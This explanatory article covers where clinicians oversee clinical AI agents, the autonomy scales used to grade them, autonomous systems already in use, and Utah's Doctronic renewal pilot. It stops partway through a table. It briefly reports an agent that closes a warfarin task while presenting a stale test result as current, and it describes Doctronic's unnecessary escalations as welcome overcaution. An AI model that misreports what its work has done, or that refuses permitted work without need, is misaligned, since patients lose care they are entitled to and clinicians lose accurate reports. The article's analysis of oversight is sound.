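# Where to keep a human in the loop in clinical AI, and how that role changes as agents take on patient care

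## What does "human in the loop" mean in clinical AI?

"Human in the loop" means that a person must approve each output or action of an AI system before it takes effect. In medicine, that person is usually a doctor, nurse or pharmacist, and the output may be a draft note, a possible diagnosis or a prescription ready to send.

People also use the phrase loosely, for any AI system that involves a clinician in some way. This groups together arrangements that protect patients differently. A doctor who reads every prescription before it goes out can stop a bad one, while a doctor who reads a sample of last month's prescriptions can only help prevent future bad ones. The phrase also fails to distinguish judgement (deciding what is wrong with a patient and what to do about it) from presence (being with the patient and answerable to them), although a clinic can hand judgement to a machine and still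 keep a clinician present.

### Tools that advise and agents that act

Computers have advised clinicians for decades. The early systems applied rules that experts wrote by hand, such as showing a warning when a doctor orders a drug that clashes with one the patient already takes. Later systems learned from data and produced a prediction or a risk score. *Medical AI Agents for Clinical Decision Support* (Dinc and Ardic, 2026) describes both kinds as reacting to an input and then stopping. A chest X-ray model, for example, interprets the image, and a clinician handles all the care that follows.

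A clinical AI agent is an AI system that carries out several steps of a care task, using tools such as the patient record or the ordering system. Dinc and Ardic break its work into planning (splitting a goal into steps), action (running the steps through those tools), reflection (checking the results) and memory (keeping the patient's context over time). For example, an agent given the goal of improving a patient's blood-thinning treatment could look up the guidelines, estimate the risk of bleeding, check for drug interactions and recommend a schedule of tests.

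Zhu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems*, give a more formal definition of a medical agent. It has six parts (perception, reasoning, planning, memory, tool use and reflection on its own actions) and works under what they call partial observability, meaning that it can't observe the illness directly. It uses images, old reports and the results of its own tool calls to keep revising an estimate of the patient's true condition. A doctor also has to infer the illness from indirect evidence, but in a chain of automatic steps, an early mistake can affect many later steps before anyone checks. Safavi-Naini, Meftah and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Clinical AI Competency in Human Cognition Through the Clinical World Model*, warn that one misread laboratory value can lead, unnoticed, to a wrong list of diagnoses and then to a harmful recommendation.

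An AI agent can work through ten steps and stop at a draft, so calling a system an agent does not mean it acts autonomously. An action is autonomous if it takes effect on a patient's care without a clinician approving that particular case, and whether an agent takes such actions depends on how the clinic sets it up. Ardic (2026), in *Clinical AI agents*, therefore treats human oversight as a safeguard of the deployment, not as part of the definition of an agent. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a review of the field, makes the same distinction, describing drafting a set of orders for a clinician to approve and placing those orders as different levels of agency.

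Clinicians seem to make this distinction on their own. In interviews for *Healthcare Professionals' Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work*, doctors and nurses distinguished consulting a tool from delegating part of a workflow to it, although the interviewers' briefing had not introduced the difference. One nurse expected the system to relieve some of the organisational work but would still want to know what it had been doing.

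### In the loop, on the loop, in command

*Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI*, which the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI presented in April 2019, is a standard source for the vocabulary of oversight. The first of its seven requirements covers human agency and oversight and lists three approaches.

A human in the loop must approve each of the AI's decisions before it takes effect. A human on the loop monitors the AI as it acts and can intervene. A human in command decides whether, where and within what limits to use the AI, without reviewing each case. A hospital can use all three at once. If an AI system renews prescriptions, the medicines committee might allow it to handle only certain drugs (in command), a pharmacist might watch outgoing renewals and cancel doubtful ones (on the loop), and a doctor might have to sign any dose change (in the loop).

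Patients can't tell from any of these labels whether the oversight works. *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work*, a scoping review, distinguishes between doing the task, having the authority to decide, and being accountable afterwards, which a signature tends to merge. A signature proves that a checkpoint exists, but real control also requires a reviewer with enough information, time, competence and independence, and a practical way to interrupt or correct the process. The scoping review found no study in its set that had tested accountability or redress after an AI-related error.

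Lawmakers have also begun to define what counts as human review. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) reports that Utah, which has let an AI system renew prescriptions in a pilot, published draft legislation in November 2026 that defines "meaningful review." A licensed provider would have to evaluate "the specific output for the specific individual" before it reaches the patient.

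### Five levels of autonomy

The three modes describe the human's position. They do not describe how much the machine does, and for that several authors have proposed scales. The most useful for clinical agents is the five-level gradient that Liu and Liu (2026), in *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, published in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research* in November 2026. For a patient who takes a blood pressure drug, the levels would look roughly like this:

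| Level | What the AI system does | What the clinician does |
|---|---|---|
| A0: informational support | Shows recent readings and current drugs | Interprets them, decides, writes the order |
| A1: advisory decision support | Recommends renewal at the same dose | Accepts or rejects the advice, writes the order |
| A2: human-confirmed execution | Prepares an order that is ready to send | Authorises this order for this patient, which releases it |
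| A3: bounded delegated action | Sends the renewal itself if the case falls within set limits | Approves the limits, monitors, takes the cases outside them |
| A4: adaptive autonomous management | Manages the blood pressure over months, adjusting drugs and tests as results arrive | Supervises the arrangement and takes over when necessary |

The level depends on who has the authority to execute the action and whether a human authorises it for the specific case. Once an arrangement has a level, Liu and Liu also describe it by how strongly the output influences the decision, how far ahead the action reaches, and how much the system can change its own scope.

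The level applies to a task and an action within a particular workflow, not to the product. One piece of software may display a kidney test (A0), prepare a renewal for signature (A2) and send an appointment reminder by itself (A3), so a single label would be wrong for most of what it does. The level can also differ between clinics that use the same software. Renewals run at A2 if the clinic requires a doctor to release each one, and at A3 if it does not.

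The human's role can even change from patient to patient. *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare* (Jia, Evans and colleagues, 2025) proposes an algorithm that acts alone on a subset of cases and supports the clinician on the rest. Work by Safavi-Naini and colleagues gives another reason to define the role this narrowly. They describe clinical competence along eight dimensions, including the condition, the care setting, the task and the authority that people assign to the AI, and argue that success at one combination is very weak evidence about another. For example, a system's success at drafting renewals doesn't prove that it can be relied on to send them.

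Liu and Liu mark two boundaries on the scale. Between A1 and A2, the AI begins to prepare actions that a single approval can set off. Between A2 and A3, it begins to run them without anyone approving the case at hand. The second boundary matters more because up to A2, a clinician reviewing the patient's case has a chance to catch a mistake before it reaches the patient. From A3 upwards, stopping a mistake depends on safeguards set up beforehand, namely limits on which cases the system may handle, monitoring, and a rule for escalating cases to a clinician. Liu and Liu propose that clinics record the system's permissions and operating conditions in an "automation scope of practice", and the evidence for each grant of authority, along with the remaining risks, in an "autonomy safety case".

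The boundary is less clear in a busy clinic than in the written definitions. An order that needs only one click is easy to approve without review, and automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when one's own check would have shown it wrong, makes that worse. A doctor who approves forty renewals without opening one is formally working at A2 but in practice close to A3. Liu and Liu partly address this problem by requiring the authorisation to be explicit, informed and specific to the case, but an audit log of clicks can't show how informed each authorisation was.

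Liu and Liu's gradient is also an untested proposal. They call for independent evaluation of whether different people would assign the same level to the same arrangement.

### Simpler and longer scales

Zhu and colleagues use only three levels. In assisted operation, a clinician confirms every decision. In cooperative operation, the agent divides up the task and calls its tools unprompted, and a clinician reviews the result before any clinical action. In fully autonomous operation, the agent runs a whole workflow and escalates the exceptions. They think no current system fully does this. These levels are easy to remember, but they have no obvious place for a system that does one small task on its own, such as sending a routine renewal under a protocol.

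Utah's draft also has three classes but divides systems differently. As Nonalgorithmic reports, an assistive system takes no clinical action without a provider's decision, a directive system acts under an approved written protocol before a provider reviews the action, and an integrated autonomous system diagnoses, treats or prescribes without meaningful review. A0, A1 and A2 all fall roughly into the assistive class. The other two classes cover systems past the delegation boundary, where a regulator has most to worry about.

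The six-level scales are based on the levels engineers use for self-driving cars. *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* (Shujaat, 2026) runs from no AI autonomy (L0) through assistive (L1) and advisory (L2) systems to conditional autonomy (L3), high autonomy (L4) and full autonomy within a narrow setting (L5). Shujaat also classifies tasks rather than devices, and puts the turning point at L3, where the AI first acts on the clinical environment. Levels on different scales are not equivalent, so calling a product "level 3" is unclear unless the scale is named. Shujaat's example of L3 is a robot that guides a dental implant along a path the dentist has approved for that patient. The same robot could count as A2 under Liu and Liu's test, because a human has authorised the case.

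Authors also disagree about whether clinical AI should move up these scales towards greater autonomy. PHTI, an American institute that assesses health technology, applies four levels to prescribing in *Clinical AI Evidence and Policy Requirements for Scaling Adoption* (2026). It places most commercial products at the lower two levels and argues that achieving the full value of AI requires progress towards the upper two. Liu and Liu call greater autonomy optional and think A1 or A2 may remain right for some tasks. The scales alone don't settle this question, because the answer depends on the benefits and drawbacks of the human check.

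### One renewal, step by step

*Enhancing Physician Resilience to Generative AI* recommends dividing a workflow into separate tasks and setting the level of review for each before delegating any of them. It bases that level on the task's clinical risk, how easily someone can verify the output, how urgent the task is, and how much it depends on a physician's sense of the context.

For example, a 41-year-old woman might use her clinic's app to request a renewal of lisinopril, a common blood pressure drug, because her supply runs out next week. Lisinopril can raise potassium in the blood and, in some patients, impair the kidneys, so her clinic wants occasional blood tests. It can also harm a fetus. An agent could carry out every step of handling her request, and a human could be involved in any of them.

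1. Identify the patient. The agent matches the request to a record. A receptionist who confirms the name and date of birth can catch a mix-up between two patients. Further along hardly anyone can, because the wrong patient's file looks perfectly coherent.
2. Read the record. The agent collects the dose, the other drugs and the diagnoses. A pharmacist who compares its summary with the record can catch an outdated dose or an omission. If another hospital started a second drug that raises potassium and keeps its own records, the pharmacist will have to ask the patient.
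3. Ask about symptoms. The agent sends questions about dizziness, cough, swelling of the face and pregnancy. A nurse on the telephone can catch what the questions did not ask for, such as that she has been taking half the dose to make the tablets last.
4. Check the laboratory results. The agent looks for potassium and kidney function. A clinician who sees only the abnormal results will catch a high potassium and miss a test that never took place, so this position works only if "no recent result" also comes up for review.
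5. Decide. The options are to renew, change the dose, stop the drug or escalate. A prescriber here can catch bad judgement: her pressure has been too high for a year and renewing the same dose is the wrong answer, or she would rather try something else. But the prescriber sees what the first four steps have supplied, and unless she reopens the record she is checking the reasoning and taking the facts on trust.
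6. Send. Whoever releases the order can catch a gap between the decision and the order, such as the wrong strength or the wrong pharmacy. This is the clinic's last chance for prior approval. If a prescriber gives it, the action is at A2. If the order goes without her, it is at A3.
7. Follow up. A nurse who owns the list of overdue tests and unanswered messages can catch a side effect or a missed blood test. Retrospective review of a sample of renewals can show a pattern that no single case reveals, for instance that the agent renews too readily for people with weak kidneys. It comes too late for the first of them.

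An AI agent can complete a task without doing it well. *Recoverability-Centered Trajectory Governance for Long-Horizon Clinical AI Agents* (Liu and Liu, 2026) cites a benchmark on which agents completed 93% to 100% of their tasks, but the quality of their triage, the sorting of patients by urgency, ranged from 32% to 88%.

The same paper describes a failure that a check on any single step could miss. A patient on warfarin, a blood thinner that requires regular tests, is travelling when a test falls due. The agent postpones the test, continues the drug, reports that the last result was in range and closes the task. Each action is defensible, but if closing the task deletes the only reminder, no one is responsible for the test any more, and people may start to treat the old result as current. Liu and Liu argue that a missing result is a sign of uncertainty, not evidence that the patient is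 well. They propose a ledger that lists each duty with a deadline and a responsible owner, and keeps it open until someone verifies that it is done or cancels it for a recorded clinical reason. For the woman on lisinopril, the postponed potassium test would stay on the ledger after her tablets arrived.

Her renewal could run under any of the three kinds of oversight. If a prescriber releases the order, a human is in the loop at step 6, however much the agent did before that. If the agent sends the order and a pharmacist can cancel it before she collects the tablets, a human is on the loop. If the medical director has restricted the agent to patients with a stable dose, a recent blood test and no symptoms, and nobody reviews individual renewals, a human is only in command. Her safety then depends on whether those restrictions screen out the cases that a receptionist, a pharmacist or a nurse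 would have caught.

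## What does AI already do without a clinician's approval?

Several AI systems already carry out parts of patients' care without a clinician approving the case. They set insulin doses, screen eyes for diabetic damage, report normal chest X-rays, discharge people with harmless moles and phone patients after surgery. Each has limits, and a person takes the cases outside them.

| System | What it decides alone | What it may not decide | Who takes the other cases |
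|---|---|---|---|
| Insulin controllers (Control-IQ, Omnipod 5) | How much background insulin the pump delivers | Who should use it, or which insulin | The patient, with help from the diabetes clinic |
| LumineticsCore (eyes) | Whether a person with diabetes needs an eye specialist | Treatment, or whether other eye diseases are present | An eye specialist |
| ChestLink (chest X-rays) | That an X-ray is normal | What is wrong with an abnormal one | A radiologist |
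| DERM (skin) | That a lesion is harmless | How to treat a suspicious one | A dermatologist |
| Telephone agents (Hippocratic AI, Dora) | What to ask and answer, and when to hand over | A new diagnosis or prescription | A nurse or doctor |

### Insulin pumps that adjust their own dose

People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, and the dose they need changes with food, exercise and sleep. Automated insulin delivery connects a glucose sensor and a pump to a controller, software that calculates each dose and makes the pump deliver it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, authorised the controller Control-IQ in December 2019.

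FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* for a competing system, Omnipod 5, describes how it adjusts insulin. Every five minutes, the software uses current and predicted glucose to raise, lower or pause insulin delivery, aiming for a target the user sets between 110 and 150 mg/dL. If the sensor sends nothing for 20 minutes, the pump gives no more than the preprogrammed background dose until a valid reading arrives. Most of these systems are "hybrid", meaning the patient still has to tell the pump about meals.

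FDA's *Classification of the Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* (2022) legally requires this kind of fallback. Manufacturers must show that treatment stays safe when the connection fails. The controller may normally use only sensors and pumps that FDA has cleared for the purpose, and it must log its commands, faults and alarms. Healio's *FDA authorizes marketing of first interoperable insulin dosing controller* (2019) reports the agency's warning that the system could still miscalculate or delay a dose.

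Regulators also limit which patients can use these devices. Omnipod 5's original clearance excluded children under six, pregnant women and people on dialysis, mostly because nobody had evaluated its safety for them. It also excluded anyone taking hydroxyurea, a drug that can make the sensor read too high and the pump give too much insulin. Regulators can relax such limits as they get more evidence. Control-IQ was at first limited to people aged 14 and over with type 1 diabetes, according to a record reproduced by Innolitics, a regulatory consultancy. Innolitics' *Control-IQ+ technology* shows that Control-IQ's successor also covers people with type 2 diabetes and pregnant women with type 1.

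These systems have the strongest evidence of any autonomous clinical software. Researchers usually measure time in range, the share of the day that a patient's glucose stays between 70 and 180 mg/dL. *Glycaemic control and variability with different commercially available hybrid closed loop systems* (Di Molfetta, Di Gioia and colleagues, 2025) cites a pooled gain of 10.9 percentage points over other insulin treatment, or about 2.6 hours a day. Its own analysis of 37 randomised trials found that adults spent about 71% of the day in range and children about 64%, but it pooled only the treated groups, so it can't show how much the systems helped. In type 2 diabetes, *Closed‐Loop Automated Insulin Delivery in Patients With Type 2 Diabetes* (Ali, Bilal and colleagues, 2026) found a gain of about 22 percentage points across ten trials with 786 adults.

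Automated insulin delivery may help even patients on dialysis. *Automated Insulin Delivery for Patients with Type 2 Diabetes*, a review, describes a trial in which 26 dialysis patients used a different, fully automated system. Their glucose was in the target range 53% of the time, compared with 38% on conventional treatment. The one episode of severe low glucose during the automated period happened while the algorithm was not running.

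No clinician approves the individual doses, but the patient stays on the loop, hears the alarms and can turn the automation off. FDA's summary for Omnipod 5 therefore also rules out people who can't hear or see well enough to notice its alerts.

It is less clear that patients should approve each dose. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* describes a trial of software that recommended mealtime doses but did not deliver them. The analysis included 33 people. Users accepted 79% of the software's recommendations, compared with 94% of those from an ordinary calculator, and their glucose control was no better. The trial did not compare advice with automatic delivery, so it can't show whether overriding the software did any harm.

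### Eye screening in primary care

LumineticsCore, formerly called IDx-DR, lets a primary care clinic screen people with diabetes for retinal damage without an eye specialist. Diabetes can cause this damage long before a person notices any change in vision. Staff photograph both retinas, and the software's result is either to refer the patient to a specialist or to test again in 12 months. If the photographs are too poor to analyse, the software gives no result, and the clinic has to retake them or refer the patient.

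*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) tested the system on 900 adults with diabetes and no known retinal disease. Staff at ten US primary care sites, who had no experience of retinal photography, took the pictures after brief training. For comparison, an independent reading centre graded a more thorough set of images of the same eyes. The preset minimum scores were 85% for sensitivity (the share of diseased patients the test catches) and 82.5% for specificity (the share of healthy patients it correctly clears). The system scored 87.2% and 90.7%, and the FDA authorised it in April 2018.

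About one in eight patients with the disease therefore got a negative result. The repeat test a year later gives the clinic another chance to catch it, if the patient comes back.

The benefit also depends on the care patients would otherwise have received. In *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth*, Wolf, Channa and colleagues (2024) randomised 164 young people with diabetes to an AI examination at their diabetes clinic or to the usual referral. Everyone in the AI group completed an eye examination, compared with 22% of those referred. But only 16 of the 25 patients with an abnormal AI result then saw an eye specialist.

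### Normal chest X-rays

ChestLink, made by the Lithuanian company Oxipit, writes the final report on chest X-rays that it classifies as normal with high confidence and leaves all others to a radiologist. It received European certification in 2022.

In *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI*, Plesner, Müller and colleagues (2023) ran ChestLink on past X-rays from 1,529 patients at Danish hospitals, using specialist chest radiologists' readings as the correct answers. ChestLink flagged 1,090 of the 1,100 abnormal X-rays. Its confidence was high enough to clear only 120 of the 429 normal ones, or 7.8% of all the X-rays. That would save a hospital's radiologists little work, though clinics with healthier patients could expect a larger saving.

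How much work the software saves also depends on how cautious it has to be. *Using AI to Identify Unremarkable Chest Radiographs for Automatic Reporting* (Plesner et al., 2024) tested another company's product at different thresholds. When the software had to catch 99.9% of the X-rays with findings, it could clear about a quarter of those without. At 98%, it could clear about half. Whoever configures the system makes that trade-off, not the people reading individual X-rays, so it is a decision for the human in command.

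Both Danish studies were retrospective, so no patient's care depended on the software's report. Breast screening has better trial evidence, but the main trials changed how many radiologists read each mammogram, and at least one still did.

### Skin lesions

DERM, from the British company Skin Analytics, analyses a magnified photograph of a skin lesion. Some hospitals in England use it for patients whose family doctors have referred them urgently for suspected skin cancer. Most of these patients turn out not to have skin cancer. DERM can discharge a patient whose lesion it classifies as harmless. A dermatologist sees the rest, including patients with lesions DERM isn't allowed to assess, such as those under a nail.

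In *Real-world post-deployment performance of a novel machine learning-based digital health technology for skin lesion assessment*, Thomas, Hyde and colleagues (2023) studied DERM's use in the health service. Among 8,571 lesions with a confirmed outcome, two versions of DERM caught between 95% and 100% of melanomas, the most dangerous common skin cancer. Between 15% and 31% of cases were eligible for discharge. Some of the paper's authors worked for Skin Analytics.

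Missed cancers are hard to count when discharge is automatic, because discharged patients seldom have a biopsy. A missed cancer may be found only if the lesion grows and the patient returns. In 2025 NICE, which advises England's health service on treatments and technology, supported using DERM while hospitals collect more evidence, including on how well it works on black and brown skin.

### Agents that telephone patients

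An AI telephone agent can't wait for a clinician to approve each sentence before the patient hears it, so the clinic has to rely on limits set beforehand, live transfer to a nurse, and review of the call afterwards.

Hippocratic AI, a US company, sells language-model agents that call patients to prepare them for procedures or check on them after they leave hospital. The company doesn't allow the agents to diagnose or prescribe. Its main safety evidence is its own study, *Real-World Evaluation of Large Language Models in Healthcare* (2025), in which more than 6,000 clinicians, mostly nurses, played patients in about 307,000 test calls. The clinicians rated the latest version's advice as correct 99.4% of the time. A nurse playing a patient probably describes symptoms more clearly than a frightened person just home from surgery, so this figure can't be taken as the agents' accuracy on real calls.

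Dora, an agent from the British company Ufonia, has been tested with actual patients. In *Accuracy and safety of an autonomous artificial intelligence clinical assistant conducting telemedicine follow-up assessment for cataract surgery* (Meinert, Milne-Ives and colleagues, 2024), Dora called 225 people after cataract operations while eye doctors supervised. Judged against the doctors' decisions, it identified patients who needed further review with 94% sensitivity and 86% specificity. It would have discharged four patients whom the doctors would not, but none of the four turned out to need more care. Ufonia staff took part in this study too, but it compared Dora's decisions with those of doctors and covered a narrow set of questions about one operation.

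Some agents now do more than check in on patients. MedTech Dive reports that Limbic's AI voice agent provides cognitive behavioural therapy by telephone. The service runs under TEMPO, an FDA pilot that lets companies collect real-world data without the authorisation usually required before sale.

### What the accepted systems share

Each of the four established systems has a narrow task. DERM, for example, assesses only whether a lesion could be cancer, not what would be best for the patient. Each system also takes a fixed kind of input, such as two retinal photographs or a stream of glucose readings, so testers can measure how often it is wrong on thousands of similar examples.

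They also have a safe default, which is an action that does little harm when the result is unclear, and a way to refer the patient to someone who can settle it. The three imaging systems do both by sending uncertain cases to a specialist. The most consequential decision they make alone is that a person needs nothing further for now, so their dangerous errors are missed diseases, which nobody notices at the time.

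Insulin controllers are different because they give a drug that can kill if the dose is too high. This risk is acceptable because feedback is fast. Each adjustment is small, and the sensor shows its effect soon enough for the controller to correct itself. Few other treatments give such quick feedback. If an AI system raised the dose of a blood pressure drug, it could take weeks to learn whether the new dose was right.

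### Do language-model agents fit the pattern?

The closest example of AI acting without a clinician's approval is UpDoc, an app that helps adults with type 2 diabetes adjust their insulin. FDA cleared it as a drug-dose calculator on 23 December 2025, according to FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* (2025). McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the company announced clearance for what it called the first medical software to use patient-facing large language models.

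Patients report their glucose, meals and symptoms to the UpDoc app by voice or text, and it tells them how much insulin to take. According to FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* for UpDoc, a clinician chooses the insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the glucose target and the rule for changing the dose, and the software applies that rule. Any later update covered by the clearance must keep the dosing deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always give the same dose. The summary lists no clinical studies and does not mention a language model.

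Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026) interprets the device as a language model that handles the conversation and a calculator that applies fixed rules, though Innolitics was unsure whether the June announcement concerned the same device. If that interpretation is right, the main danger is that the language model misinterprets or misrecords a fact, such as entering a glucose of 70 as 170, and the calculator then correctly applies the rule to the wrong number.

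An earlier system with this design helped patients reach the right insulin dose sooner. *Use of Voice-Based Conversational Artificial Intelligence for Basal Insulin Prescription Management* (Nayak, Vakili and colleagues, 2023) randomised 32 adults to usual care or to a smart speaker that adjusted their insulin by fixed rules, under a protocol their clinician had approved. Speaker users took a median of 15 days to reach the right dose, while fewer than half of the usual-care group reached it within the eight-week trial. Speaker users had an average of 7.3 dose changes, against 1.6 in the usual-care group. Both groups had a similar number of mild low-glucose episodes, and neither had a severe one. Most of the benefit probably came from adjusting the dose often, which a busy clinic can't do. The trial was small, and Vakili is now UpDoc's chief executive.

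Open-ended agents fit this pattern less well. A therapy call has no fixed input, and the question the agent has to answer can change halfway through. The safe default is to hand over to a human, but the agent first has to recognise that it can't handle the call. An insulin pump can use a clock to detect that its sensor has sent no data for 20 minutes, but a voice agent has no equally simple way to detect that a patient's "I'm fine" is untrue.

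People who build and use clinical AI systems describe them as tightly supervised. *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now* (Aránguiz Dias, Jafari and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 20 people in the US, including developers, researchers, physicians and a nurse practitioner, conducted between August and December 2025. Nearly all said that current systems need continuing human oversight, and one called them "0% autonomous". Another described an assistant for programming brain stimulators that cuts the clinician's time from fifteen minutes to five, but the clinician still reviews the settings. A third asked a group of agents which clinical trials suited a patient, and got four trials on some runs and none on others.

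Aránguiz Dias and colleagues conclude that fully autonomous AI does not exist in clinical settings. This conclusion is too broad, since insulin controllers and LumineticsCore had been working in the US for years. It is more convincing as a description of language-model agents making clinical judgements in late 2025. The sample leaned towards researchers and developers, so it provides weaker evidence about ordinary wards. Ardic found that most evidence on clinical agents came from technical tests and prototypes, with few prospective studies in routine care.

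Regulators have moved slowly on generative AI, the kind that produces new text or images. After FDA published a discussion paper on it in August 2026, a government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the agency had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component but none that used generative AI. That appears to conflict with UpDoc's announcement, unless FDA considers the language model to be outside the function it cleared. *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reported that by November the agency had received hundreds of comments and was still planning its policy.

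The FDA has also given several generative tools breakthrough designation, which offers companies closer contact with the agency and faster review, but not permission to sell. Hall (2026), in *Generative Vision Language Model for Chest X-Ray Gets FDA's Breakthrough Device Designation*, describes one that interprets chest X-rays and drafts the report, and *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026) announces the same status for another company's drafting software. According to Innolitics, Limbic's therapy agent is already on the US market without clearance, through TEMPO, and the company will use the data it collects there to apply for authorisation. Utah's prescription-renewal pilot also lets an AI system treat patients while evidence is still being gathered.

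## What has Utah's AI prescription pilot shown?

In Utah's pilot, doctors who checked an AI system's prescription renewals agreed with most of them. As of about August 2026, the pilot had not yet tested the step it is best known for, renewing prescriptions without a doctor checking first.

The AI system belongs to Doctronic, a company that also offers a free health chatbot and sells video visits with doctors. Utah admitted the company to a regulatory sandbox, a programme in which a state waives certain rules so that a company can test a product under supervision. The state's licensing division agreed not to act against Doctronic for letting software authorise prescription renewals, a task normally reserved for licensed prescribers. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) calls the pilot the first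 state-approved programme in the country to let an AI system legally take part in such decisions.

### How the pilot works

To renew a prescription in the pilot, a patient confirms that she lives in Utah, picks her medicine from a list of about 190 and pays $4, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026). The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite its title, describes the full procedure. The patient must also prove her identity and photograph the pill bottle or an old label. The software compares the photograph with her record at Surescripts, a network that holds prescription histories, and a chatbot asks whether the drug is working, what else she takes and what has changed in her health. The software then either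 sends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days to her pharmacy or escalates the case to a doctor.

The system can't start a drug or change a dose. The list leaves out controlled substances, injections, short courses of antibiotics and, according to the state, drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. Patients can ask for a human at any point. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI system and can refer it to a Doctronic doctor.

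The agreement reduces doctors' review over three phases. In Phase 1, a doctor reviews every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. In Phase 2, the system begins to act without prior approval, and doctors review every renewal afterwards. In Phase 3, they review only a monthly sample of 5–10%, along with whatever the system escalates.

Under the agreement, Phase 1 covers the first 250 patients and Phase 2 the next 1,000, but Nonalgorithmic and Medical Economics (2026) both say the 250 applies to each group of drugs separately. Patient counts alone may not determine when Phase 1 ends, because the state has said that Doctronic must demonstrate consistent safety first.

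Doctors were still involved seven months after the launch, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. Matt Pavelle, a Doctronic co-founder, described the arrangement as "doctors in the loop", with the AI doing all the work. Although the AI is the country's best-known autonomous prescriber, it was not supposed to act on its own for at least those seven months.

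### What does 97% agreement mean?

Doctronic says its results show 97% agreement with human doctors. That figure, which is less simple than it sounds, comes from a data sheet the state published in May 2026 on the pilot's first five months.

Fierce Healthcare reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first doctor to review those recommendations agreed with 91% of them. When the first doctor wanted more information, a second doctor looked at the case. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two thought the renewal was appropriate.

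Asking for a second opinion only when the first doctor questions the AI's recommendation can only raise the agreement rate. Of every 100 renewals the AI recommended, the first doctor questioned nine, and the second doctor sided with the AI on about six of those. No second doctor reviewed the other 91. If the second doctors had reviewed all 100 and also questioned nine, including three of the same ones, both doctors would have agreed with the AI on only 85. Those reviews could therefore support an agreement rate of 85%, 91% or 97%, depending on whether agreement requires both doctors, the first one or either one.

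In State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state's medical licensing board, officials reported that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. If so, the AI performed much like another doctor working from the same notes, and a reviewer's disagreement with it isn't necessarily a sign that the AI was wrong. That is a respectable result, but the reviewers worked for Doctronic and judged each renewal on information the chatbot had gathered.

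The system also seems to err towards caution. It escalated 28% of cases, and the reviewing doctors thought 31% of those escalations were unnecessary, or about nine of every 100 requests. Marginal Revolution's *Doc in a Box* (2026), a favourable blog post, called the results "very reasonable". It quotes the state's data sheet, in which officials described overcaution as "appropriate and welcome" in a new system. Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's other founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more. This would help patients who now wait for a doctor without needing one, but the doctors' earlier reviews would be weaker evidence about the changed system.

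At the pilot's launch, a state spokesperson told Axios that the AI's recommendations matched doctors' in more than 99% of cases (*Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions*, 2026). That figure probably came from the company's own study of 500 urgent-care video visits, in which the AI's treatment plans matched doctors' 99.2% of the time and its leading diagnosis matched theirs 81% of the time. Urgent care mostly involves new complaints, so the study provides little evidence of how well the AI can decide whether someone should stay on a blood pressure drug.

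### The October figures

On 22 October 2026, the radio station KUER and the Utah Investigative Journalism Project published data that Doctronic had reported to the state. According to Nonalgorithmic's summary, patients made 2,317 requests from January to September, and the AI completed fewer than 600. Doctors flagged 13 renewals for safety concerns, and both reviewers disagreed with the AI in each case.

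The pilot is therefore much smaller than its founders expected. They told Fortune (2026) in January that tens of thousands of Utah patients could use the system in its first year.

The completion figure is harder to interpret. Fewer than 600 of 2,317 is at most 26%, yet the May data sheet had the AI recommending renewal in 72% of cases. The two figures probably count different things, since many people may have asked for a drug that wasn't on the list, failed the identity check or given up before the AI reached a decision. The May sheet can't confirm this because it gives no case numbers, an omission that the blog post *If it looks like a press release* criticized at the time.

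The 13 flagged renewals are consistent with the 97% agreement rate. If the doctors reviewed all of the nearly 600 completed renewals, 13 is a little over 2%, close to the 3% in which neither doctor agreed with the AI in the first five months. The two groups may largely be the same cases. But a patient would get a very different impression from hearing that two doctors considered roughly one renewal in 45 unsafe than from hearing "97% agreement."

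Doctronic also reports no adverse events. At about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* recorded no serious safety incidents and noted that the company had rated its AI's disagreements with doctors as minor-to-moderate risk at worst. In Phase 1, though, a doctor can stop a bad renewal before it reaches the patient, so the absence of reported harm reflects the AI and the doctor working together.

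Ten volunteer clinicians are reviewing the company's figures on the state's behalf. Until they report, most of the evidence on the system's accuracy comes from the company that sells it.

### How much can a clean record prove?

If the system completes a phase without a serious error, its true rate of serious errors could still be above zero, because a run of good cases can be luck. Statisticians use the rule of three to estimate an upper limit for that rate.

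If the chance of a serious error in each case is p, the chance of seeing none in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so the upper bound is about 3/n.

| Cases with no serious error | 95% upper bound on the error rate | Serious errors this would allow in 100,000 renewals |
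|---|---|---|
| 250 (Phase 1) | 1.2%, or 1 in 83 | 1,200 |
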